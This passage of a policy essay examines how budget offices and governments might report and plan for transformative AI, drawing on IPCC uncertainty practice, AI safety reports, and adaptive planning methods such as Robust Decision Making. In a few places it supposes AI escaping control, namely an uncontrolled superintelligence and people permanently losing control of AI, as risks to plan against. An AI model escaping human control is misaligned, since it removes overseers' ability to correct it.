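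Neither subject has a good past record, and forecasters of AI have to rely on analogies. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for progress in AI up to 2030, developed by the OECD, and give each a historical counterpart:

- **Progress stalls:** The speed of passenger aircraft climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.
- **Progress slows:** Researchers discovered many antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s, then far fewer.
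- **Progress continues:** The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades.
- **Progress accelerates:** DNA sequencing improved at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020.

The analogies show that a technology can take any of these courses, but not which one AI will take. They also provide little evidence about how AI would affect the economy.

The literature on AI is smaller than that on climate. The IPCC's sixth assessment had more than 700 authors, who assessed tens of thousands of papers. The AI Safety Report has 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the research institute BISI. But a small literature need not prevent an office from reporting an outcome. The IPCC's low-confidence sea-level projections relied on one model and one survey of experts. An office could likewise use the few models of an economy transformed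 by AI, provided it called the evidence limited.

Speed is a more serious problem. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. Bengio and colleagues report that AI can complete software tasks that take people half an hour with 80% reliability, and that the length of tasks it can complete this reliably has doubled about every seven months. If that trend continued for six years, AI could complete tasks that take a person about 620 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work. The United Nations panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months. At four months, the tasks would be ones that take a person 63 years of full-time work. Both figures are only extrapolations, but either trend would leave an IPCC-style assessment badly out of date before the next one appeared.

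One forecast has already gone out of date this way. In the February 2026 Safety Report, experts gave AI a 50% chance of solving 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2030. By July, the United Nations panel was reporting a best score of 88% on a set that also includes harder problems. Budget offices are better placed than the IPCC to keep their forecasts current, because most already publish a new outlook every year.

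Government approval of the text would probably work badly for reports on transformative AI. It gives the IPCC's summaries political weight, and *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) notes that negotiators at the UN climate talks don't usually question the approved text. But if every sentence needed consensus, the United States or China could block a finding about its own companies. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. An independent budget office doesn't need approval for its wording and would gain little by seeking it.

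AI's future also depends on what readers of the assessment do. The IPCC puts human choices into emissions scenarios, then estimates how the ice would respond to each. An office forecasting AI can't separate human choices from their effects as neatly, because decisions about investment, regulation and hiring are part of how AI would transform the economy. It can partly separate them by stating which policies it assumes. Budget offices already project what would happen under current law, and they could extend this to laws on AI.

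They could also tie the economic effects to what AI can do instead of to a date, just as the IPCC's burning embers diagrams tie climate risks to temperature. AI capability is much harder to measure than temperature, though. The United Nations panel notes that models score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, so those tests can't be used to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.

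According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, the IPCC's sixth report made human responses a fourth component of climate risk, alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For example, a sea wall may encourage people to build behind it. A budget office could likewise count premature spending of the expected gains from an AI boom as part of the risk.

### A finding for a 50-year budget outlook

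Here is how an American budget office might report AI in 2026. The wording, the main range and the thresholds are invented.

> If AI does not transform the economy and current laws stay in force, GDP in 2076 will likely be 2.0 to 2.7 times its present size after inflation, which means average growth of 1.4–2.0% a year (medium confidence). AI may transform the economy before 2076. The Office does not know the probability, and readers should not assume that it is low. Published estimates of yearly growth if AI can do most human work range from about 3.5% to 30% (low confidence). Public debt could then be far lower or far higher than in the main projection. This transformation could happen if AI learned to complete long projects without supervision and employers used it to replace workers. Its owners could spend the earnings on more machine labour, and AI could speed up its own improvement.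 Wages, and the taxes on them, might shrink as a share of GDP. The Office will review this assessment every year, and sooner if AI can reliably complete month-long projects without supervision. It will revise the main range if output per hour grows by more than 4% a year over five years, or if labour's share of income falls below 50%. It will consider the transformation less plausible if AI stops improving for several years.

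The first paragraph gives the main range and its condition in one sentence, so that people are less likely to quote the number alone. "Likely" has the IPCC's meaning of at least a 66% chance, but only as long as the condition holds. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI transforms the economy and takes GDP outside the range. If the chance of staying within the range is otherwise exactly 66%, the overall chance is

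0.70 × 0.66 ≈ 46%.

On the IPCC's scale, that is only "about as likely as not". The overall chance falls below one half if the reader puts the probability of transformative AI above 24%. The office can therefore let readers choose their own probability and still give them what they need to adjust the range.

The second paragraph is the separate low-confidence statement. It avoids the phrase "low-likelihood", which the IPCC's 2025 workshop found misleading. The 3.5% growth figure is the economists' median forecast in the Chicago Fed survey for US growth by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and the 30% figure comes from Epoch AI's GATE model. They show how far published estimates differ, but nobody has shown a 66% chance that actual growth will fall between them. "Low confidence" applies only to these growth figures.

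AI could move public debt in either direction, so an office couldn't draw this outcome as a single dashed line, the way the IPCC draws extreme sea-level rise. The United Nations panel cites a model of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero. If the share fell to 5%, total wages would be about a sixth lower, even though the economy would be ten times as large. Whether public debt rose or fell would then depend largely on how well the government taxed profits.

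The third paragraph sets out the mechanism, so that readers can accept one step and dispute another. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* reports criticism that the IPCC's risk assessments describe too little of the knowledge behind their low-confidence judgements. The office could avoid the same criticism by reporting the evidence for each step. On the replacement of workers, for instance, the United Nations panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

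The finding's last paragraph lists what would change the assessment. The office would need to test its thresholds on past data, since an ordinary boom might cross them too. Economic statistics would also give a late warning, because growth would already have changed by the time they crossed a five-year threshold, so the finding includes a milestone for AI's abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters raised their estimate to 18%, presumably from the 8%, when they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Reaching the milestone would therefore be a good reason to review the outlook early.

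### What the two international reports on AI do

Budget offices would find this easier if they could cite an authoritative assessment of AI, as coastal planners cite the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel on AI now provide part of such an assessment. Governments called for the report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The UN General Assembly set up the panel on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations.

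| | IPCC | Bengio and colleagues (Safety Report) | United Nations (panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | More than 700 authors in the last cycle | A team of over 30, with advice from many other experts | 40 experts appointed for three years |
| How often | Every five to seven years, with special reports | Roughly every year | Every year, with briefs on particular topics |
| Role of governments | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
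| How it expresses uncertainty | Scales for confidence and likelihood | Ordinary words, scenarios and some forecasters' probabilities | "Broad consensus" and a list of evidence gaps |
| How far it looks ahead | To 2100 and beyond | Mostly to 2030 | Short, medium and long term, without dates |

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the Safety Report. Advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on it, as do companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but its writers decide what goes in. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The encyclopedia entry *International AI Safety Report* also lists a "Key Update" in October 2025.

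The report's writers disagree about AI in much the same way as the field does. They include Tom Davidson, who takes explosive growth seriously, and Sayash Kapoor, who considers AI a normal technology. Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan are among the senior advisers. The report often states that experts disagree and explains both positions, and its sections list gaps in the evidence.

Bengio and colleagues consider all four OECD scenarios plausible by 2030 but give none a probability. In the fastest scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and can work as a remote employee, although robots still mostly lag behind people. The scenario doesn't use the term AGI, but it describes something close to it, so the report treats something like AGI as plausible within four years. The scenarios cover what AI can do, but not what would happen to GDP or public debt afterwards.

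The UN panel had much less time. Its members first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report in July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They serve in a personal capacity and decide the content themselves. No member has to endorse every point, and the report doesn't record who dissented or on what. The United Nations says the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

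The United Nations panel names AGI once, in a list of things that people have called AI. Its long-term outlook includes self-improving agents, an "exponential acceleration of the technology" and AI as an economic actor. That could describe transformative AI, but the panel gives no date, probability or level of confidence. It is more explicit about what it doesn't know on the economy, reporting that forecasts differ by an order of magnitude and that researchers can't yet say with confidence whether gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for the whole economy.

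The panel's report also has an apparent error that a longer review might have caught. The main text gives 1.2% a year as the median estimate of AI's contribution to US productivity in a recent survey of economists and other experts. A footnote describes the same 1.2% as total factor productivity growth, which would include growth from sources other than AI. An office that copied the figure from the main text would greatly overstate what the economists expected from AI.

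The two reports aren't independent of each other either. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, at least two other members were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. An office that rates evidence by the IPCC's rules shouldn't count the two reports as two lines of evidence.

Neither report gives growth rates or a probability of transformative AI for a 50-year outlook. The UN panel could provide these in one of its briefs. The subjects it suggests for briefs include the environment, child safety and financial markets. Long-run economic growth is not among them, but the list is open to other subjects.

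### AI as a tool for writing IPCC reports

The IPCC has its own decisions to make about AI. Buck and colleagues discuss whether its authors should use AI to find papers, assess them and explain the results to readers. They describe four possible futures up to the end of the current assessment in 2029 or 2030, which differ in how far people trust AI and how much of the work it does:

- **Rise of the agents:** AI agents search the literature and update draft chapters, while human authors check their work.
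- **Superior truth machine:** People trust AI more than human experts, and outside groups use it to produce rival "shadow" versions of IPCC reports.
- **Anticipatory resistance:** Authors have too many papers to read but fear that using AI would damage the report's credibility.
- **Public backlash:** AI can do much of the work, but using it exposes the IPCC to attack.

Buck and colleagues worry that a chatbot summarising a report may drop the report's carefully chosen language about uncertainty, a concern that applies to budget offices as well. Two officials who ask about melting permafrost might get slightly different answers. Engineers can make the answers more consistent, but the chatbot may then repeat the same mistake to everyone. Buck and colleagues suggest that the IPCC could prepare a collection of its main statements, with their confidence language, for training AI. Budget offices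 could do the same with their projections and the conditions attached to them.

The paper says little about how AI might affect emissions. It mentions in one sentence that other researchers study AI's greenhouse gas emissions and its effect on the energy transition, and it lists AI's energy use, job losses and a possible financial crash as causes of a public backlash. Buck and colleagues don't ask how AI might change the growth, population or technology behind emissions scenarios. This is reasonable in a paper about how to write reports, but it means they imagine agents doing much of IPCC authors' work by 2030 without considering what such agents would do to the economy.

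### Authority and silence

An official statement labelled "low confidence" could still make speculation look like established knowledge. Buck and colleagues cite social scientists who argue that IPCC reports can steer research and policy without anyone acknowledging it, an effect they call "de facto governance". One of the studies they cite is about climate engineering, which authoritative assessments helped turn into something for governments to regulate. If a budget office published a growth rate of 30%, ministers might similarly start to quote it, and AI companies might use it to ask for subsidies.

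Officials also tend to drop the caveats. The UN panel's report lists several questions that the panel can't answer with confidence. At the report's launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "The science is here," and "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). In the United Nations press release, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill described the report's findings on unequal benefits as "independently verified", although the panel had reviewed existing research without replicating it.

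The usual reply is that readers also infer a judgement from what a forecast leaves out. Someone who sees only a forecast that GDP will be 2.0 to 2.7 times its present size will reasonably conclude that the office considers a tenfold rise very unlikely. Some planners may have made this mistake with the IPCC's 2007 sea-level figures.

This is a good argument against saying nothing, but it doesn't show that the office should publish the 30%. Stating a plain condition would also be better than saying nothing, and would give ministers no dramatic number to quote, but it wouldn't tell a pension planner what to prepare for. The office could add the mechanism and the likely direction of the effects, such as a smaller share of income going to wages, and leave the growth estimates in a technical paper. That would reduce misuse of the estimates, though fewer people would read them.

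The office would also need a reason to single out AI from everything else that might happen in 50 years. The IPCC's rule is to present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern. AI seems to qualify, since a government-commissioned report already treats AI with human-level cognitive abilities as plausible by 2030. The office could cite that report to show that it hadn't taken the idea from a few enthusiasts, but it would still have to defend any growth figures itself.

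## The view that plans should depend less on the forecast

Supporters of decision making under deep uncertainty start from the decision rather than the forecast. They look for plans that do acceptably well in many different futures and that people can change as they learn more. A pension planner who follows this approach would choose rules that work whether or not AI transforms the economy by 2050, without having to know which will happen.

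*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* contrasts this with "predict-then-act" analysis, in which experts first agree on a forecast and advisers then calculate the best policy for it. Critics say that method rewards experts for sounding more certain than they are and lets opponents of a policy attack the forecast without discussing the policy. Supporters of the alternative think people can often agree on what to do while disagreeing about the future. A minister who expects AGI by 2030 and one who thinks AI is overrated might both want better statistics on wages and profits. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions".

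### Robust Decision Making

The best-known method, Robust Decision Making, came out of arguments at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, about computer models of war. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the conflict. The modellers declined, saying that their models provided insight, not predictions. RAND researchers later realised that even if nobody trusted a model to predict what would happen, they could still find where a plan would fail by running the model thousands of times.

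The method has five steps:

1. **Frame the decision.** Officials and the people affected list their goals, the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, and the models that connect these.
2. **Test plans in many futures.** A computer simulates each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, without asking which is most likely.
3. **Find out what makes each plan fail.** An algorithm searches the results for a simple condition that separates failures from successes, such as a drought of a certain length and severity.
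4. **Compare the trade-offs.** One plan may fail less often but cost more.
5. **Improve the plans and repeat.** Analysts often do this by adding signposts and triggers.

A signpost is an indicator that planners watch for signs of change, and a trigger is the value at which an agreed action starts. If a city starts rationing when its reservoir is 40% full, the water level is the signpost and 40% is the trigger.

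### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. A 1922 compact divides 15 million acre-feet a year among the states, and a 1944 treaty promises Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The river no longer carries that much. Gardner (2026), in *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water*, reports that its flow since 2000 has been about 20% lower than in the twentieth century.

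In 2010, the states that share the Colorado River and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, began a study of the river's supply and demand up to 2060. With RAND's help, they combined many possible series of river flows with six demand scenarios and two scenarios for operating the dams, which gave 23,508 futures. The existing rules failed in many of them. Lake Mead, the country's largest reservoir, was in danger if the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million.

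The team then tested packages of measures such as saving water on farms, recycling wastewater and desalination. In the simulations, managers started the next measure on their list when the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years fell below set values. This approach had more balanced results than the fixed plans of doing nothing new or doing everything at once. Managers still spent too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. In later simulations, starting measures earlier prevented more shortages but could cost more.

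The later work also reintroduced probability. If planners gave a severe decline in the river's flow about a 30% chance, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would need more radical ones.

A severe drought followed. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), the river averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year from 2012 to 2021, the worst ten years on record. The Bureau has since used the method to compare options for replacing the two lakes' operating rules, which expire in 2026. It tested each option in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 series of river flows with three sets of starting water levels.

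The Bureau defines robustness as the percentage of futures in which an option meets a goal. One goal is to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Just below that level, its dam can no longer generate electricity. The Bureau also looked for the conditions under which each option fails. An option called Supply Driven would probably miss the Lake Powell goal in any ten-year drought that averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet. The last such drought averaged slightly less than that. Officials can see, without a forecast, that this option needs wetter weather than the region has recently had.

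The states have not agreed on a plan. Winslow (2026) reports in *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal* that the federal government issued its own in August. The Bureau of Reclamation had intended the new rules to last about 20 years, but the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announces a ten-year framework with detailed rules for only two years. Snider (2026) reports in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona* that the plan may also end up in court. Both lakes reached record lows in August. The Bureau's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) concludes that the actions of the past two decades were not robust enough to stop the decline. Its *Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) warns that even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise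 the reservoirs in the driest futures.

The new rules start in 2027, so it is too early to judge them. The earlier study did identify a dangerous kind of drought, and the region then had a worse one. But knowing when the plan would fail didn't get the states to agree on who should use less water. Their dispute was largely about who should bear the losses, and better analysis of uncertainty can't do much to settle that. A government that wanted to move taxes from wages to profits would probably face the same problem.

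### Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways

Dutch researchers developed a related method, Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, which focuses on the order and timing of actions. Planners first work out what condition, such as a metre of sea-level rise, would make each possible action no longer good enough. They use scenarios only to estimate when that condition might occur. They then draw a map, like a metro map, that shows which actions can follow which. The map helps them avoid dead ends, such as building houses on the only land where a future flood barrier could go. Finally, they choose what to do now, what to keep possible for later, and which signposts to watch.

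A trigger has to come well before the limit, because actions take time. If the sea rises steadily,

trigger = limit − yearly rise × years needed to act.

Suppose a city's flood barrier can cope with 1 metre of sea-level rise and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year, the city must start planning the replacement when the rise reaches 0.7 metres. At 20 millimetres a year, it must start at 0.4 metres.

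London's plan for the Thames Estuary works in much the same way. Engineers designed the Thames Barrier, which has protected the city since the early 1980s, to last until 2030. When the Environment Agency planned for the rest of the century, it found that the barrier could probably serve until about 2070. In its 2012 plan, the agency therefore set out several routes, including improving the barrier and building a new one downstream, instead of choosing a replacement. It checked that these routes could be extended to cope with as much as 2.7 metres of sea-level rise. It also chose ten indicators to monitor, including sea level, the condition of the defences and new building on the flood plain, and promised regular reviews.

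As a result, the agency moved the deadline for raising defences in west London from 2065 to 2050 in its 2023 update to the plan, and the decision about the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. London has avoided paying for a new barrier decades too early and still has time to build one.

But the Thames is easier to plan for than AI, because sea level rises slowly, anyone can measure it, and engineers know roughly what height of water a wall will hold back.

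### A choice between three plans

Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare its taxes and pensions for transformative AI. It can plan on the baseline and make no extra preparations, prepare fully now, or prepare in stages, taking a few cheap steps now and the expensive ones only if certain triggers are reached. The costs below are invented, in billions of dollars, and include the preparation and any harm that follows.

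A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best available plan for that future. The best plan costs 0 without transformative AI and 20 with it.

| Plan | Cost without transformative AI | Cost with it | Regret without it | Regret with it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Full preparation | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Staged preparation | 8 | 35 | 8 | 15 | 15 |

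In hindsight, some other plan always turns out better than staged preparation, but not by much. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would therefore choose staged preparation, and it would not need a probability to do so.

Probabilities can show how much disagreement the choice survives. If *p* is the probability of transformative AI, the expected costs are

- baseline: 100*p*
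- full preparation: 30 − 10*p*
- staged preparation: 8 + 27*p*

Staged preparation is cheaper than the baseline if *p* is above about 11%, and cheaper than full preparation if *p* is below about 59%. An economist who puts the probability at 15% and an AI researcher who puts it at 50% should therefore choose the same plan, and the government can act on it before they agree on the probability.

If the government had considered only the other two plans, the economist would have chosen the baseline and the researcher full preparation, because full preparation becomes the better of the two at a probability of 27%. The economist and the researcher can agree only because somebody thought of a third plan. Supporters of these methods spend much of their effort inventing such plans, which may be the most useful thing they do.

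The disagreement still matters at the extremes. Someone who puts the probability at 5% should prefer the baseline, and someone who puts it at 80% should prefer full preparation.

The choice also depends on what the government means by "robust". If it wants the least bad worst case, it should prepare fully, because that plan never costs more than 30, while staged preparation can cost 35. If it counts the futures in which each plan is cheapest, staged preparation scores zero because it is never the cheapest. Analysts using Robust Decision Making often wait to choose a rule until they have talked to the people the decision will affect. That is sensible, but two competent teams could then recommend different plans from the same table.

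### A tax system that relies on wages

Staged preparation needs particular actions, signposts and triggers. Take a country where workers receive 60% of national income and owners of capital the other 40%. The government collects 30% of wages and 10% of capital income. If L is labour's share, the government's share of national income is

0.30 × L + 0.10 × (1 − L),

which comes to 22%. Each time labour's share falls by one percentage point, the government loses 0.2% of national income. Suppose it needs at least 20% to pay for pensions and services, which tend to get more expensive as a country gets richer. The tax system then stops being good enough when labour's share falls to 50%.

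The trigger depends on how fast the share falls and how long a reform takes:

trigger = 50% + yearly fall × years needed to act.

If labour's share falls by one point a year and a reform takes five years, the government must start when the share reaches 55%. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, the share falls from 60% to about 45% in six years, or 2.5 points a year. The trigger would then be 62.5%, which is above today's share, so the government would have to start before it saw any fall.

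A better approach is to shorten the time the reform takes. The government could pass a standby law now that sets out new taxes on profits or spending but doesn't switch them on. If switching them on took one year, the trigger would be 52.5% even in the fast case. The law would cost little if AI changed nothing, and a later parliament could repeal it.

Some actions can't be sped up much. Companies can move profits abroad, so a tax on AI profits might need an international agreement. More than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax for large companies in 2021, after years of negotiation, and the first of them applied it only in 2024. The table shows what a staged plan might include, with illustrative times and triggers.

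| Action | Time it takes | Signpost | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish wages, profits and tax receipts every quarter | 1 year | None needed | Now |
| Pass the standby tax law | 2–3 years | None needed | Now |
| Negotiate how countries will tax AI profits | 5–10 years | None needed | Now |
| Pay part of pensions from general taxes | 2 years | Payroll tax receipts | 10% below projection for a year |
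| Switch on the standby taxes | 1 year | Labour's share of income | Below 53% |

Anything that takes many years has to start now, because no economic statistic would give enough warning. But not every step has to be taken now. Negotiating and drafting take few resources, while raising taxes on profits unnecessarily could do real damage.

Triggers also give false alarms, because labour's share moves with the business cycle and statisticians revise it. The government could wait until the share had been below 53% for two quarters, but that would add half a year to the time needed to act. If the share was falling by 2.5 points a year, it would drop by another 1.25 points in that time. The government would then have to raise the trigger to about 54%, which would cause more false alarms.

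Planners can also check whether their own assumptions are failing. The Social Security trustees, for example, expect labour's share of US GDP to recover from 58% by 2035. If it were still 58% in 2030, the projection would have gone wrong, whether or not AI was the cause. The trustees could publish this test beside the assumption with almost no extra work.

### What governments and think tanks have done

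Several institutions have written AI scenarios for officials to test their plans against. In a stress test, an institution checks whether a plan or a balance sheet would hold up in a difficult hypothetical future.

The most practical set of scenarios is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in which the British Government Office for Science updates scenarios it first wrote in 2023. For the original set, officials chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed those that made no sense, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to select five. The new edition adds job loss as a separate uncertainty. In its mildest scenario, Slow Burn, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them, the economy grows substantially, and many people lose their jobs. The scenarios assume no new action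 by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what difference they make.

An OECD working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail on AI's abilities and less on their consequences. It describes the four trajectories that the International AI Safety Report later used, from stalling to accelerating, and rates AI in each on abilities such as language, creativity and handling objects. It also adds variants, including AI that can do professional work but learns little from experience. Its evidence ends in October 2025, before this year's results in mathematics.

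In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop on national security. About 30 people from government, research and industry attended. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the workshop's five scenarios, which range from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. The scenarios in between include several competing superintelligences and a single superintelligence controlled by one actor. The paper recommends that governments prepare now for AGI or superintelligence within five years.

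*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is the most story-like set of scenarios. It tells five stories year by year, each with two endings. In one story, progress levels off and AI becomes cheap, local and useful. In that story's alternative ending, criminals use freely available models for a wave of cyberattacks.

| Exercise | Scenarios | Main subject | Numerical probabilities |
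|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | 5 | Economy, jobs, security and geopolitics | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 4, with variants | What AI can do | None |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 5 | National and global security | None |
| CFG | 5, with 10 endings | Politics, power and society | None |

All four exercises extend only to about 2030, so they are of limited use for a 50-year budget or a sea wall. A pension planner could use them as starting points, but would have to work out what happens in the following decades.

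There is also little evidence so far that these exercises have changed anything. The Government Office for Science writes that departments have used its earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, but its foreword and summary don't mention a policy that changed as a result, and neither do the summaries of the other three. This is weak evidence of failure, because governments rarely publish how they tested a policy, and three of the four exercises came out only this year. But the Environment Agency can point to dates in the Thames plan that changed. A department that has tested its plans against AI scenarios could publish something similar, such as an assumption that failed and how the department responded.

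Central banks, which have the most experience with stress tests, regularly check whether commercial banks could survive a severe recession, usually one with falling output, rising unemployment and falling house prices. A test for transformative AI would need a different combination. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, US unemployment reaches 11.9% while GDP grows by more than 15% a year. Office workers might be unable to pay their mortgages during a boom. Interest rates might also be high because companies were borrowing to build data centres, so a central bank might not be able to cut them to help. A supervisor could test that case and, separately, a crash in AI investment, which would look more like an ordinary recession.

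### When change outruns the triggers

Adaptive plans assume that people will notice a change while they still have time to respond, which may not be true of AI. The Government Office for Science cites estimates by the research organisation METR of the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, it would reach a month of full-time work in about another year. The office warns that these tasks don't represent all work, and companies may take much longer to use such abilities. Still, if a government reviewed its plan every five years, the whole change could happen between reviews.

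Suppose there is a 50% chance that transformative AI, if it comes, arrives too fast for the staged plan to work. If that happens, the government loses the 8 it spent on early steps and suffers the full harm of 100. The range of probabilities for which staged preparation has the lowest expected cost then shrinks from 11–59% to about 22–30%. If the chance of being too late is above 60%, staged preparation never has the lowest expected cost. When being too late is possible, its largest regret is also 88, which is more than the largest regret from doing nothing.

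People who agree on the probability of transformative AI may still disagree about the plan if they disagree about the speed of change. Someone who expects AI to spread over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, has good reason to prepare in stages. Someone who expects AI to improve itself within months should want the slow preparations finished beforehand.

Somebody also has to act when a trigger is reached. A parliament can ignore its own trigger, especially if the companies it would tax have become the country's largest users of machine labor and its largest political donors. An automatic rule would help, but a later government can repeal it.

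### Outcomes that cannot be reversed

Waiting and adjusting is a good strategy when mistakes can be corrected. A city that builds its sea wall too low can raise it later. But if people permanently lost control of AI, or if a small group used AI to take permanent power, it would be too late to adjust the plan.

For such outcomes, the trigger has to be something that happens before the danger, such as a company starting to train a system above a certain level of ability. Cass-Beggs and da Mota go further and recommend that no one develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable. That is close to full preparation, and it would delay the benefits of AI in every future where the danger turned out to be small, so governments would have to ask how likely the danger is. They can't settle this with the regret table either, because if extinction counts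 as an almost unlimited loss, preventing it comes out best however unlikely it is. Fat-tailed risks cause the same difficulty for expected values.

Keeping options open can also have drawbacks, because a country that waits to see how AI develops may find that others have set the rules.

### Who chooses the futures

The methods are meant to work without agreed probabilities, but someone still has to choose which futures to test. Suppose analysts test a plan in 1,000 futures, and it succeeds in all of them except those where AI transforms the economy. The plan passes in 95% of the futures if 50 of them include transformative AI, but in only 40% if 600 do. The Bureau of Reclamation stresses that its robustness scores are for ranking options and aren't probabilities. But the ranking can also depend on the mix of futures. A plan that succeeds only in the futures with transformative AI would score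 5% in the first case and 60% in the second, so it would rank below the other plan in the first case and above it in the second.

Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* reports a similar problem, the criticism that the Bureau's estimates of river flow don't allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring. An early RAND study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies used 1,611 futures, the result of an extensive search for variety, but it capped the spread of new technology at the fastest past rate. That limit was reasonable for solar panels, but a similar one in a study of AI would remove much of what the study was supposed to test.

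Writers of AI scenarios also make such judgements. CFG began with nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out worlds in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy. This is a fair choice for planning against danger, but a reader who counted the scenarios would overestimate the danger of open models. CFG decided against giving its scenarios likelihoods, yet one of its main conclusions is that futures without disruption are unlikely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota likewise call a stall in AI progress unlikely.

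Minimising the largest regret avoids counting futures, but it makes the decision to include one even more important. If the government in the example had left transformative AI out of the table, the baseline would have had no regret. Including it at a probability of one in a billion would have affected the choice as much as including it at 50%. In practice, analysts include futures they find plausible, which means something like "not too improbable".

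Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that these methods give more attention than standard decision theory to how people structure a decision. This makes it easier to see where people make judgements. Analysts can also report the condition under which a plan fails, such as labour's share falling below 50%. That condition stays the same however many futures they include on either side of the threshold. Readers can then decide for themselves how worried to be.

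To share the choice, the Bureau of Reclamation put a simplified version of its analysis online, where people could design their own rules for the reservoirs, set their own goals and see how the rules performed. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies, and the Bureau used some of what it learned to design two of its official options. A finance ministry could build a similar tool for taxes and pensions that also lets users change how many of the futures include transformative AI.

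## The disputes that divide these views

People who agree about AI can still disagree about how to report it. A budget official might expect AGI by 2040 and still want to keep it out of the outlook. They might think that today's plans won't matter in a world with AGI, that nobody can assess an event without precedent, or that a wrong guess would damage the office. Better forecasts of AI would not fully settle any of these arguments.

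### Whether today's plans would still matter

The case for planning as if AI will not transform the world has four steps:

1. A plan is worth making only if it changes how things turn out.
2. If AI transforms the world by 2070, people will be so rich, or in so much trouble, that today's plans will make hardly any difference.
3. Today's plans for 2070 therefore matter only if AI does not transform the world.
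4. So planners should assume that it won't.

This would be convenient for an institution that can't agree on a probability. Suppose a government is choosing between two plans. The average advantage of one over the other is

p × (advantage with transformative AI) + (1 − p) × (advantage without it),

where p is the probability of transformative AI. If the first advantage is zero, p affects the size of the total but not which plan is better, unless transformative AI is certain.

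But plans cost money before AI arrives. If a sea wall built today would be useless in 2070, a city that builds it wastes money it could have kept by waiting, so the first advantage isn't zero. In the earlier example of a $100 million wall, waiting became the better choice once p passed 44%. Step 2 is therefore false of a plan's costs, though it may be true of its benefits. If AI would make those benefits worthless, planners should take AI into account and spend less on the plan the more likely they think AI is.

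*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to households. It suggests that people who expect transformative AI soon should save a percentage of what they would save for a normal future.

### A sea wall, a pension and a tonne of carbon

Human extinction would make almost any plan irrelevant. Short of that, AI would affect different decisions in different ways.

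| Today's decision | AI could make it irrelevant if | AI could make the problem worse if | AI would leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a sea wall | Robots can build walls cheaply | Faster growth adds to warming and puts more property at risk | Floods that happen before AI arrives |
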